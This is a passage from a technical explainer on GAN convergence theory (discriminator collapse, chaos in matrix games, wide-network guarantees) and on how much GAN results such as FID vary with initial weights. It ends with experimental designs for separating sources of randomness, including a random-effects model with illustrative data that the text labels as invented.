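Some popular alternatives don't have this effect. Wasserstein GANs, which limit the discriminator's slope and compare average scores, don't generally converge on the Dirac-GAN with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step. The discriminator's best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as the generator crosses the data, and a few gradient steps aren't enough to make that change. Adding random noise to the samples does produce convergence near the solution. Mescheder and colleagues found that the $R_1$ and $R_2$ penalties did only slightly better than unregularised training on two-dimensional toy datasets, with the best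 hyperparameters chosen for each method. On harder image datasets, unregularised training quickly collapsed, while training with $R_1$ stayed stable.

### A discriminator that can get stuck

In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator is a single slope that gives the generator a usable direction unless the slope is zero. Li, Madry and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, studied a GAN whose discriminator can lose part of its ability to tell real samples from generated ones. The real data are an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and unknown means. The generator is a mixture of the same form, with its two means as its only parameters. The discriminator outputs 1 inside two separate intervals on the line and 0 outside them, and its four parameters are the intervals' endpoints.

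The objective is $\mathbb{E}_{real}[D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{gen}[1-D(x)]$, which equals 1 plus the real probability inside the intervals minus the generated probability inside them. The best intervals cover exactly the places where the real density is higher than the generated density. Two intervals are always enough, because the difference between two such mixtures changes sign at most three times. With the best intervals, the objective equals 1 plus the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions.

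Li and colleagues compared two ways of training this GAN. In the first-order version, the generator's means and the endpoints all take gradient steps simultaneously. If $g(x)$ is the real density minus the generated density at $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size, a right endpoint $r$ moves by $\eta\,g(r)$ and a left endpoint $\ell$ by $-\eta\,g(\ell)$. An interval therefore expands at an endpoint where real data are denser and shrinks at one where generated data are denser. In the optimal-discriminator version, the endpoints move directly to their best positions before each generator step.

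Li and colleagues proved that training with the optimal discriminator converges from almost any reasonable start. Suppose the true means and the starting means all lie within a distance $C$ of zero, and the two means in each pair are at least $\delta$ apart, where $\delta$ is small. With a suitable step size and enough steps, the generator ends within total variation distance $\delta$ of the real distribution. The number of steps needed is polynomial in $1/\delta$ and $e^{C^2}$, because the generator's gradient is very small when its means start far from the true ones. The proof also adds a tiny amount of noise to the updates to avoid a probability-zero set of starting points where the method might fail.

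The generator's means must start apart because two equal means would receive identical updates forever. A random draw almost never makes them exactly equal.

This is compatible with the traps in the original GAN loss, which also assume a perfect discriminator, because the data are different. Those traps involve separate points, and a generated point that moves from one to another doesn't lower the loss until it arrives. Normal distributions overlap everywhere, so the loss changes as soon as a mean moves. Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on the size of the gradient, as long as the means are bounded and separated and neither generated mean coincides with a true one.

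The first-order version has no such guarantee, and the evidence that it fails comes from simulations. With true means at −0.5 and 0.5, Li and colleagues show that training converges from one starting point, oscillates wildly from another before the two generated means merge, and settles on the wrong distribution from a third as the gradients vanish. Training also failed often when they drew the discriminator intervals at random.

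The mechanism they identify is discriminator collapse. In their example the true means are −2 and 2, the generated means start at −1 and 2.5, and the left interval starts as [−1, 0.2]. The caption gives the right interval as [−1, 2.5], which overlaps the left one and is presumably a misprint. The left interval collapses as follows:

1. The real density is higher than the generated density only to the left of about −1.5 and between about 0.66 and 2.24. The left interval lies entirely in the gap between these regions.
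2. At its left end, −1, the real density is 0.123 and the generated density 0.200, so this end moves right. At its right end, 0.2, the densities are 0.057 and 0.111, so that end moves left.
3. Generated data are denser at every point in between, so the ends keep closing in. If the generator stays still and the step size is 0.3, they meet after about two dozen steps.
4. An interval with no width adds nothing to the generator's gradient, so the generator no longer gets any signal from that half of the discriminator.

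The generator then moves the wrong way, because the discriminator no longer gives it a gradient towards the real data on the left. With the best discriminator, the gradient on the generated mean at −1 is 0.127, which moves the mean left towards the true mean at −2. If only the right-hand region has an interval, the gradient is −0.049 and the mean moves right.

Li and colleagues ran the full training from this start, and after many iterations both intervals had collapsed. Both also collapsed under unrolled training, which computes the generator's gradient through several future discriminator steps. Under the update rule, a collapsed interval could reopen if the generator moved enough to make the real density higher there, although Li and colleagues write that it never can. But when both intervals have collapsed, the generator gets no gradient, so it cannot move and the deadlock is permanent.

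In this model, an optimal discriminator does not depend on its starting weights, so only the generator's starting point could matter, and the theorem shows that it has little effect. Under gradient steps, the same generator starting point can lead to success or failure depending on where the discriminator's intervals began.

### Local and global convergence

A method converges locally if it reaches the solution from every starting point in some neighbourhood of it, and globally if it does so from every starting point in a stated region that isn't limited to points near the solution. Li and colleagues' theorem is global because the starting means may lie anywhere in a box, as long as they are apart. Most results for neural-network GANs are local.

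The main theorem of Mescheder and colleagues, for example, covers general GANs trained with $R_1$ or $R_2$. It makes three main assumptions: the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the discriminator at the solution is flat around the data, and the discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the solution. Under these assumptions, simultaneous and alternating training both converge at a geometric rate if the learning rate is small enough and training starts close enough to the solution. The theorem doesn't give the required distance. Huang and colleagues extended the proof to RpGAN with either penalty or both.

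Huang and colleagues also provide the clearest example of how little a local guarantee can mean for a random start. Their comparison of the classic loss and RpGAN on Stacked MNIST also included runs with $R_1$ alone:

| Loss | Penalties | Modes recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RpGAN | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| RpGAN | $R_1$ only | diverged | – |
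| Classic | $R_1$ only | diverged | – |

The paper that proves RpGAN with $R_1$ alone is locally convergent also reports that it diverged early in training. Changing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help, but adding $R_2$ stabilised both networks' losses.

Their explanation is that random starting weights are very unlikely to lie in the neighbourhood the theorem covers. Early in training, the generated samples are far from the real ones. $R_1$ restrains the discriminator's slope only at real samples, so a powerful discriminator can become extremely steep at the generated samples. In the failed runs, the slope at generated samples exploded, and $R_2$ restrains the slope at those samples. This problem can't arise in the Dirac-GAN because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere, which makes the two penalties identical.

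Huang and colleagues' second argument is that $R_1$ acts approximately like adding noise to the real data, and $R_2$ like adding noise to the generated data. Together they blur both distributions, which makes them easier to bring together when they start far apart. For the same reason, the main experiments start with a penalty ten times stronger than the final one and weaken it over the early part of training.

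This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the starting point, because Huang and colleagues didn't start a run near the solution to check that $R_1$ alone works there. Mescheder and colleagues trained a GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with $R_1$ alone, and the StyleGAN family, a widely used series of image generators, also relies on it, so whether it fails may depend on the network. How often the penalties are applied also matters. When Huang and colleagues applied both penalties only once every eight batches, training failed completely on Stacked MNIST and several toy datasets, but FID became only slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ, a set of face photographs.

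Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the successes are less certain than the divergence of RpGAN with $R_1$, which persisted across a range of penalty strengths. A method that failed from half of all initialisations would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run.

### Chaos in zero-sum games

If training circles or spirals, a small difference in the starting weights might also grow until the outcome is unpredictable. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves a result of this kind for matrix games. In these games, two players each have a finite list of strategies, a table gives the payoff for every combination, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, the standard example, both players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ.

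The players learn by multiplicative weights updates. Each keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned so far, and plays each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total times a step size $\varepsilon$. Cheung and Piliouras track the volume of a small set of possible starting totals as the players learn. Each step multiplies the volume by at least $1+c\,\varepsilon^2$, as long as every strategy keeps a minimum probability and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The constant $c$ is positive except in trivial games, where each player has a strategy that is always best.

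When the volume of a set of starting points grows exponentially, some of those points must move apart exponentially fast. Cheung and Piliouras therefore call the process Lyapunov chaotic. They show that a tiny gap between points can take at most a constant multiple of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to double, where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. At the centre of Matching Pennies, the volume grows by a factor of $1+\varepsilon^2$ per step, so with $\varepsilon=0.001$ it takes nearly 700,000 steps to double.

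The growth cannot continue in the interior forever, because each total changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per step and so the volume of the set can grow only polynomially. Eventually some of the paths must reach the region where a strategy has almost no probability. The result also covers a broader family of learning rules, slowly shrinking step sizes, and networks of many players. A follow-up paper, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020), compares multiplicative weights with an "optimistic" variant in both zero-sum and coordination games.

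Cheung and Piliouras's result doesn't prove that GANs are chaotic, though they describe it as a cautionary tale for GAN training. Their games have finite lists of strategies and payoffs that are linear in each player's probabilities, whereas a GAN's loss is a complicated function of millions of weights. The chaos is in the running totals rather than in the probabilities the players use. Volume can also grow when the motion is orderly. In the Dirac-GAN, each simultaneous step near the solution increases area, but the path is a simple spiral.

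The most important difference is that the proof requires both players to update simultaneously, while most GAN training alternates. When the players take turns, each update shifts one player's totals by an amount that depends only on the other's, which leaves volume unchanged. Alternating play could still be chaotic, but this argument wouldn't show it.

### Wide networks that converge from random weights

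One global theorem covers random initial weights in a neural-network generator. It comes from *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues, 2021), which considers a generator with one hidden layer of $k$ units, $G(z)=V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz)$. The matrix $V$ is random and fixed, and training changes only $W$. The discriminator is linear, $D(x)=v^\top x$, with a penalty of $\frac12\lVert v\rVert^2$. For a linear discriminator this is the $R_1$ penalty with $\gamma=1$, so the setup is close to a many-dimensional version of the penalised Dirac-GAN.

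Let $d$ be the number of noise inputs and $m$ the number of outputs. If $k$ is at least a constant times $m\,d^4(\log d)^3$, simultaneous gradient steps from random Gaussian weights $W$ and a zero discriminator reach the global solution with high probability. The error after $\tau$ steps is at most

$$5\,(1-10^{-5}\,\bar\eta\mu)^{\tau}$$

times the starting error, where $\mu$ is the discriminator's step size and $\bar\eta$ rescales the generator's. Both are at most 1. At the largest values, the formula guarantees a hundredfold reduction after about 620,000 steps.

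The theorem holds because a very wide network can change its output a lot by moving its weights only slightly. Its weights stay close to their random starting values, where the network is almost linear in them. The training problem is then nearly linear, and almost every draw of $W$ is good enough.

The theorem applies to a very weak discriminator. For a fixed generator, the best $v$ is the average real sample minus the average generated one, and the loss becomes half the squared distance between the two averages. If the data form two equal clusters at 0 and 4, a generator that puts every sample at 2 has zero loss. The theorem guarantees that the averages match from almost any starting point, but a collapsed generator can also match them exactly.

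The required networks are also far larger than those used in practice. For 100 noise inputs and a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, the formula gives about 30 trillion hidden units, before multiplying by the unknown constant. The bound on the failure probability includes the term $(n+5)\,e^{-m/1500}$ for $n$ training images with $m$ values each. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this term is about 6,450, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee of success.

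Balaji and colleagues also prove a more general theorem for deep generators with a discriminator that is linear on top of fixed random features. The theorem requires the generator's outputs to respond strongly enough to its weights at the start, and they leave open how wide a deep network has to be for that. Their model also differs from Li and colleagues' in its discriminator. A linear discriminator with a quadratic penalty has a single best setting, and the gradient leads towards it from everywhere, so no starting values are bad. Li and colleagues' discriminator uses intervals, whose endpoints can lie where every nearby improvement closes the interval. The theorem therefore doesn't show that width alone would fix a GAN whose discriminator can get stuck.

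Balaji and colleagues then trained practical GANs of different widths on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs, with five runs per experiment. FID improved as the networks grew wider, up to about 64 filters per layer for DCGAN and 128 for a residual network, and the wider models trained faster and more steadily. These results are evidence that width helps, but the proof doesn't explain them, because the networks are far narrower than the theorem requires and their discriminators are deep, with every layer trained.

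## How much do GAN results vary when the initial weights change?

For a tuned GAN on a standard image dataset, new initial weights usually change the FID by a few per cent of its mean. In the largest study of this, the spread between runs was 2 to 9% of the mean in 26 of 28 cases. Some training recipes vary far more, often because a few runs fail outright while the rest do well.

### Fifty retrainings of each method

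That study is the Google Brain comparison by Lucic and colleagues. They trained seven kinds of GAN on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Besides the original and non-saturating losses, they included:

- LSGAN, which uses a least-squares loss
- WGAN, the Wasserstein loss with the discriminator's weights clipped to small values
- WGAN-GP, the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty instead of clipping
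- DRAGAN, which penalises the discriminator's slope near the real data
- BEGAN, whose discriminator learns to reconstruct images

They also trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that learns without an adversary. The GANs shared one architecture, apart from BEGAN's discriminator.

For each method and dataset, the experiment had two stages:

1. Draw 100 hyperparameter settings at random from wide ranges, train one model with each, and keep the setting with the lowest FID. The learning rate could lie anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.01, for example, and the discriminator could take one or five steps per generator step.
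2. Train the winning setting 50 times from new initial weights, and report the mean and standard deviation of the FID.

Each run's score was its lowest FID during training. FID was measured every five epochs (passes through the training data) on 10,000 generated images.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
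| Non-saturating loss | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6* | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8* |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE (not a GAN) | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

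The figures leave out outlier runs. An asterisk marks a method that had significant ones, usually severe mode collapse or failed training.

The median coefficient of variation across the 28 GAN entries is about 6%. Lucic and colleagues conclude that most of the methods, except LSGAN, are relatively robust to random initialisation, but the variance is large enough to matter in any comparison. The VAE's coefficient of variation ranges from 2 to 7%, similar to the GANs', so variation of this size isn't specific to adversarial training.

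A claim that a GAN's results are steady has to name the dataset, because the spread can change a lot from one dataset to another. On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP had the smallest relative spread of any GAN in the table, under 2% of its mean. On MNIST, a simpler dataset, its spread was 25% of its mean, and its average FID was about three times that of the non-saturating loss. Its standard deviation on MNIST, 5.0, was also large in absolute terms, and among the GANs only LSGAN on CIFAR-10 had a larger one. LSGAN's spread was an ordinary 5 to 8% of its mean on three datasets but 55% on CIFAR-10.

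Lucic and colleagues give two accounts of which settings they used for the 50 retrainings. In their discussion of random initialisation, they write that they retrained the best models from a second search, which tried 50 settings from narrower ranges chosen on Fashion-MNIST. In their description of the main search and in the caption of the appendix plot of the retrained models, they give the wide ranges instead. They also write in the caption that the plot corresponds to the table above, so the wide search is the more likely source.

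The table describes tuned recipes, and tuning affected FID far more than the initial weights did. With its recommended hyperparameters and the Adam optimiser, WGAN had an FID of 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. After the hyperparameter search, its mean FIDs were 55.2 and 41.3. The difference on CIFAR-10 is more than 40 times the standard deviation between runs. Nobody measured how much results from the untuned recipes vary between initialisations.

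The reported spread is probably smaller than a user would see, because the study excluded outliers and kept each run's best score even if the run later collapsed. A CIFAR-10 run had 20 chances to record a good score over its 100 epochs, while an MNIST run had four over its 20 epochs.

### Runs that mostly succeed and occasionally fail

The LSGAN result on CIFAR-10, 87.1 ± 47.5, cannot come from a bell-shaped distribution. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 16% of runs below 39.6, far better than the average of any method in the column, and about 3% below zero, which is impossible for FID. Most runs probably scored close to the other methods, and a few scored very badly. For example, 44 runs at about 70 and six at about 216 would give about the same mean and standard deviation.

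In general, suppose a share $p$ of runs fails and the failed runs score worse than the others by $d$ on average. The failures alone then contribute a standard deviation of

$$d\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is large even for small $p$ when $d$ is large. In the LSGAN illustration $p$ is 0.12 and $d$ is 146.

Excluding outliers can treat such mixtures inconsistently. Lucic and colleagues give no rule for what counts as an outlier, and the entry for LSGAN on CIFAR-10 has no asterisk. Suppose they had dropped runs more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the illustration, the six failures inflate the standard deviation so much that they lie only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, so all six would be kept. If only one run in 50 had failed, it would lie seven standard deviations from the mean and be dropped. Such a rule would remove rare failures and keep common ones, so a method that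 fails 2% of the time would look as steady as one that never fails.

In *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN*, Falkiewicz, Takeishi and Kalousis (2024) compared a plain GAN, WGAN-GP and their own method, KSGAN, running each from five random initialisations. KSGAN trains the generator to reduce a multidimensional version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. On Stacked MNIST, the plain GAN recovered about 985 of the 1,000 modes in four runs but only 98 in the fifth, so no run was close to the average of 808 (standard deviation 397). WGAN-GP and KSGAN recovered all 1,000 modes from every initialisation.

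A run can also produce every mode but in the wrong proportions. On ordinary MNIST, the plain GAN produced all ten digits in every run, but unevenly. Its KL divergence from an even split averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.28, against 0.009 for WGAN-GP and 0.006 for KSGAN. Counting modes alone would have made the three methods look equally insensitive to their initial weights.

Failures of this kind still occur. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) includes results for a relativistic GAN built on the DCGAN architecture, with a loss from the same family as RpGAN. Each result covers five seeds, with three sets of 10,000 generated images per seed. The FID was 21.0 with a standard deviation of 1.7 on CIFAR-10, and 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3 on MNIST. Because FID can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies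 that a few values were much larger than the rest. For example, four seeds at about 10 and one at about 460 would give roughly the MNIST numbers.

A mild gradient penalty improved the CIFAR-10 result slightly, to 19.6 (standard deviation 1.4), but left MNIST at 111.5 (standard deviation 141.1). Since relativistic losses can avoid strict traps, failures this bad probably have another cause, such as diverging updates. The same paper describes relativistic GANs as generally less stable to train than Wasserstein GANs.

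Sun and colleagues found failures in a much smaller experiment, where the data formed two clusters of points on a line. When they narrowed the discriminator's hidden layers to 5 neurons and the generator's to 3, JS-GAN failed to recover both clusters within 5,000 iterations in two of five runs, while RS-GAN recovered them in all five. Five runs per loss are too few to estimate a failure rate. In the failed JS-GAN run they plot, however, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 0.48, its value at mode collapse, which links the failure to the predicted trap.

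The way a study summarises its runs can hide this pattern completely. In *The GAN Landscape*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) followed up the Google Brain study with larger residual networks and 128 by 128 pixel images. They trained each of their 24 fixed hyperparameter settings with five seeds and reported the median score. A median of five is bad only if at least three runs fail, so a setting that fails one time in five would show a good median about 94% of the time. Even so, they concluded that neither gradient penalties nor spectral normalisation fully solved the instability.

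### Recipes that only just work

Results tend to vary most when a training recipe is close to the limit of what it can do. Sun and colleagues trained residual GANs of several widths on CIFAR-10, using spectral normalisation throughout and at least three seeds per entry. "Bottleneck" means a residual design whose blocks narrow in the middle.

| Networks | JS-GAN FID | RS-GAN FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full width | 20.06 ± 0.18 | 19.79 ± 0.57 |
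| Half the channels | 23.36 ± 0.46 | 21.63 ± 0.51 |
| Bottleneck | 27.33 ± 1.05 | 25.05 ± 0.35 |
| A quarter of the channels | 44.39 ± 4.38 | 31.40 ± 0.78 |

At full width the choice of loss hardly matters. RS-GAN's mean FID is 0.27 better, but its standard deviation is three times that of JS-GAN. As the networks shrink, JS-GAN's FID gets worse faster and its standard deviation grows from 0.18 to 4.38, while RS-GAN's standard deviation stays between 0.35 and 0.78. This fits the landscape argument, because narrow networks are further from the width at which a generator can move its samples freely. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so JS-GAN's 0.18 at full width may be partly luck.

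Sun and colleagues also tuned the generator's learning rate for RS-GAN among four values, but for JS-GAN they kept a single rate, which had done best in most cases among the same four. A different rate for JS-GAN might have narrowed the gap at quarter width.

They also scored each generator after averaging its weights over training, a common way to smooth out the circling that adversarial updates cause. At quarter width, averaging improved JS-GAN's FID from 44.39 to 38.75 but raised its standard deviation from 4.38 to 6.28. With averaging, RS-GAN's FID improved to 26.85 and its standard deviation fell to 0.56. Averaging may remove movement within a run without bringing together runs that have settled in different places.

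Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, deliberately put their models at the limit. Good GANs of the time already covered all 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST, so the test no longer separated them. Karras and colleagues therefore used two tiny discriminators designed by Metz and colleagues, with about 500 and 2,000 parameters, and trained every method from eight random initialisations. They counted modes in 25,600 generated images per run:

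| Method | Modes, 500-parameter discriminator | Modes, 2,000-parameter discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 30.6 ± 20.7 | 628.0 ± 140.9 |
| WGAN-GP | 640.1 ± 136.3 | 772.4 ± 146.5 |
| WGAN-GP with new normalisation | 856.7 ± 50.4 | 886.6 ± 58.5 |
| The same, plus a batch-variety signal | 881.3 ± 39.2 | 918.3 ± 30.2 |
| The same, plus progressive growing | 859.5 ± 36.2 | 919.8 ± 35.1 |

The original GAN with the smaller discriminator has the lowest standard deviation in the table because it failed from every initialisation. With the larger discriminator, it recovered well over half the modes on average, but the standard deviation rose to 141. WGAN-GP has a similarly large standard deviation with both discriminators, which falls by more than half when the new normalisation raises the average above 850 modes.

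Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a count that must lie between 0 and 1,000 has less room to vary near either end. The KL divergence shows the same trend, though it is also limited, since it can't go below zero. With the larger discriminator, the divergence fell from 1.35 ± 0.55 for WGAN-GP to 0.82 ± 0.13 for the full method, so its spread fell from 41% of the mean to 16%.

Karras and colleagues' explanation of GAN failures suggests why normalisation would make results vary less between runs. They found that mode collapse tends to happen over about a dozen batches. It commonly starts when the discriminator overshoots and its gradients become exaggerated, and the signals in both networks then escalate. Their normalisation rescales the weights during training, so that all layers learn at a similar speed, and fixes the length of the generator's internal feature vectors. If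 this stops a chance overshoot from escalating, runs that start from different weights should give more similar results. Their experiment doesn't directly test whether preventing escalation has this effect, because they changed the normalisation but didn't record how many runs had escalated.

Their results varied much less on full-size networks. Over ten initialisations on CIFAR-10, the Inception Score was 8.56 ± 0.06, a standard deviation of under 1% of the mean. Their headline figure of 8.80 came from their best run and is four standard deviations above that mean. None of ten values can be that far from their own mean, so the best run was presumably not one of the ten.

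The recipe matters as much as the loss. Falkiewicz and colleagues also trained their three methods on CIFAR-10 with one discriminator step per generator step, again from five initialisations:

| Method | Mean FID | Standard deviation | Spread as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 47.9 | 10.8 | 22% |
| WGAN-GP | 44.3 | 6.6 | 15% |
| KSGAN | 41.2 | 3.3 | 8% |

In the Google Brain study, WGAN-GP had a spread of under 2% on the same dataset. The two experiments used different architectures and tuning, and they also differed in scoring, since the Google Brain study took the best FID from each run and left out outliers. The original WGAN-GP recipe used five discriminator steps per generator step. On two-dimensional toy data, Falkiewicz and colleagues found that WGAN-GP and the plain GAN failed to converge with one step, so they gave both five. The CIFAR-10 recipe used only one,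 so it may also have been close to failure. If so, its mean FID doesn't reflect this, since 44.3 is better than the 55.8 in the Google Brain study.

KSGAN's results varied least of the three, but its new distance may not be the reason, because its discriminator loss also includes both the $R_1$ and $R_2$ penalties, as in R3GAN. WGAN-GP instead applies its penalty at points between real and generated samples. Falkiewicz and colleagues report that none of the three methods approximated CIFAR-10 accurately.

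### Steady results from a trained starting point

The smallest spread among these FID results comes from a May 2026 model that doesn't start from random weights. *Midpoint Generative Models* (Shlenskii, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-step image generator against a second network, called a critic, as in a GAN. The critic takes a random mixture of a real and a generated image and estimates the average difference between the two, so it outputs a vector rather than a single score. That average is zero everywhere when the generated distribution matches the data, so the generator learns to shrink it.

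One GAN trained on CIFAR-10 from three seeds had FIDs of 2.27, 2.24 and 2.29, a spread of about 1%. In *The FID Lottery*, an image generator trained without an adversary varied by a similar amount. Across 25 training seeds, its mean FID was 34.74 with a standard deviation of 0.44, or 1.3%. When only the initial weights changed, the standard deviation was 0.29. Across several hundred trained networks, from small to very large, the spread stayed within 1 to 2% of the mean. Most of the GANs in the Google Brain table vary several times as much.

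The starting point accounts for much of the success of Shlenskii and colleagues' method, and perhaps for its steadiness. Before adversarial training, they train one network to remove noise from images, using 50 million training images (counting repeats), and copy its weights into both the generator and the critic. They then vary the length of this warm-up:

| Warm-up (millions of images) | FID |
|---|---|
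| 0 | 34.02 |
| 10 | 3.73 |
| 20 | 2.69 |
| 50 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 2.42 |
| 200 | 2.66 |

Starting from random weights gave an FID about 15 times as high as starting after the 50-million-image warm-up. Shlenskii and colleagues write that they started all their later CIFAR-10 experiments from that one warm-up checkpoint. If this includes the runs with three different seeds, those runs began with identical weights. Their spread of about 1% would then reflect only the order of the data and the random noise, and would not show how much the method depends on its initialisation. Shlenskii and colleagues describe the result as low sensitivity to the random seed within their training regime, which is consistent with this reading.

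Changing the recipe had much larger effects than changing the seed. Using two critic steps per generator step improved the FID from 2.27 to 1.99, but using four worsened it to 3.21. Shlenskii and colleagues list instability and the need for a reasonable starting point among the method's limitations.

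## How can the effect of the initial weights be separated from other randomness?

An experimenter can separate it by giving each source of randomness its own seed and then changing the seeds in a planned pattern. Many GAN studies use a single seed per run, which usually controls the first six sources in this table:

| Source | What it decides | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Generator weights | Where the generator starts | Once, before training |
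| Discriminator weights | Where the discriminator starts | Once, before training |
| Data order | Which real images share a batch | Every epoch |
| Training noise | The noise vectors behind the generated samples | Every step |
| Augmentation | Random crops, flips and similar changes to the images | Every step |
| Scoring samples | The noise vectors behind the images used for the FID | After training |
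| Hardware | The order in which a GPU adds numbers | Every operation |

Training runs on a GPU can differ even when every random seed is fixed. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum, and a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its parallel threads finish. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all randomness fixed, classifiers trained on a CPU made identical predictions, whereas the weights of those trained on a GPU diverged within 100 steps. Engineers can often switch off the non-deterministic operations. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a slowdown of about 15% when they did this for cuDNN, a library of GPU operations. Even then, identical seeds may give different results on another platform or software release, according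 to *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the documentation of the deep-learning library PyTorch.

Hardware also affects scoring. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of six text-to-image models, changing the batch size altered nearly every image even when the prompt and seed stayed the same. Anyone scoring two GANs on the same noise vectors should therefore also fix the batch size, numerical precision and GPU model.

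### Giving each source its own random stream

A random stream is the sequence of numbers that one generator object produces. With separate streams, an extra draw like the one in Fuge's notebook can't shift the other sources' numbers. They take four steps to set up:

1. Create one generator object for each seeded source in the table, and never draw from the library's global stream.
2. Derive all their seeds from one recorded root seed. NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation* describes a tool for this, `SeedSequence`, whose `spawn` function turns a root seed into child seeds with independent streams.
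3. For the training noise and augmentation, derive a new child seed at every training step. Two recipes that take different numbers of discriminator steps then still receive the same noise at the start of step 1,000.
4. Save the starting weights of both networks to files, and load them from there. A later change to the code can't then alter them.

Seeds often fail to reach part of the code, so the set-up needs checking. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of a model that handles images and text, the seed set the initial weights but never reached the code that shuffled the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the data in the same order, and the reported spread accidentally excluded variation from data order. A simple check is to change one seed, then compare the starting weights, the first few batches and the first noise vectors with those of the previous run. Only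 the one controlled by that seed should differ.

Fixing a source of randomness is different from removing it. With a fixed seed, training still uses random noise, but the noise is the same in every run. Training on the full dataset at every step removes the effect of data order, but it also changes the training procedure.

### Three designs

The simplest design varies one source of randomness and fixes the rest. Summers and Dinneen used it for image classifiers. To test the initial weights, they made cuDNN deterministic, gave every run the same data-order seed, and trained 100 networks with 100 different weight seeds. They tested each of the other sources the same way. The design takes little compute, but it measures the effect of new weights under only one data order.

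A crossed design trains every initialisation with every setting of the other seeds, so five sets of weights and four data orders need 20 runs. The experimenter can then tell whether a good initialisation stays good when the data order changes. For GANs, the generator's initial weights can also be crossed with the discriminator's. This helps test whether some discriminators start with an advantage over their particular generator, which depends on the pair and would be missed by testing either network alone.

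The third design scores each trained network several times, using a new set of generated images each time. This separates scoring noise from differences between runs. *HMB-GAN* (2026), a study of a GAN that draws vector shapes, describes three training runs for each of two generators, with 500 resampled evaluations of each run on two of its quality scores. That gives 1,500 evaluations per generator but only three independent runs. Treating all 1,500 as independent would greatly overstate how precisely the between-run spread is known.

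How much of the variation in a score comes from training and how much from scoring depends on the measure. For a molecule-sampling model in *Prefix-Conditioned Boltzmann Generators* (2026), new training runs changed one score about seven times as much as new sampling seeds did, but changed another only about as much. For yes-or-no results, evaluation noise can account for most of the variance. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 game-playing agents and evaluated each three more times with its weights fixed. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in whether an agent counted as having learned the task. A GAN's "all 1,000 modes recovered" is also a yes-or-no result, so a network near the threshold could pass on one set of images and fail on the next.

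### The random-effects model, worked through

The crossed and nested designs combine naturally. Let $S_{ijk}$ be the score of the run with initialisation $i$ and other training seeds $j$, on its $k$-th set of generated images. The two-way random-effects model, which Gregory (2026), in *STAT 516 Lec 08*, sets out in his lecture slides, is

$$S_{ijk}=\mu+A_i+B_j+(AB)_{ij}+e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $A_i$ is the lasting effect of the initialisation, and $B_j$ is that of the other training seeds. The interaction $(AB)_{ij}$ is the effect specific to their combination, and $e_{ijk}$ is the scoring noise. The last four terms are independent random draws with mean zero, each with its own variance, and these variances are the variance components. If hardware noise differs between runs, the interaction includes it, because only training the same combination again could separate the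 two.

The following FIDs are invented. They come from three initialisations crossed with three settings of the other seeds (P, Q and R), with two scorings of each run:

| Initialisation | P | Q | R | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8, 18.2 | 16.6, 17.4 | 18.8, 19.2 | 18 |
| 2 | 18.2, 17.8 | 19.8, 20.2 | 22.4, 21.6 | 20 |
| 3 | 20.6, 21.4 | 23.2, 22.8 | 21.8, 22.2 | 22 |
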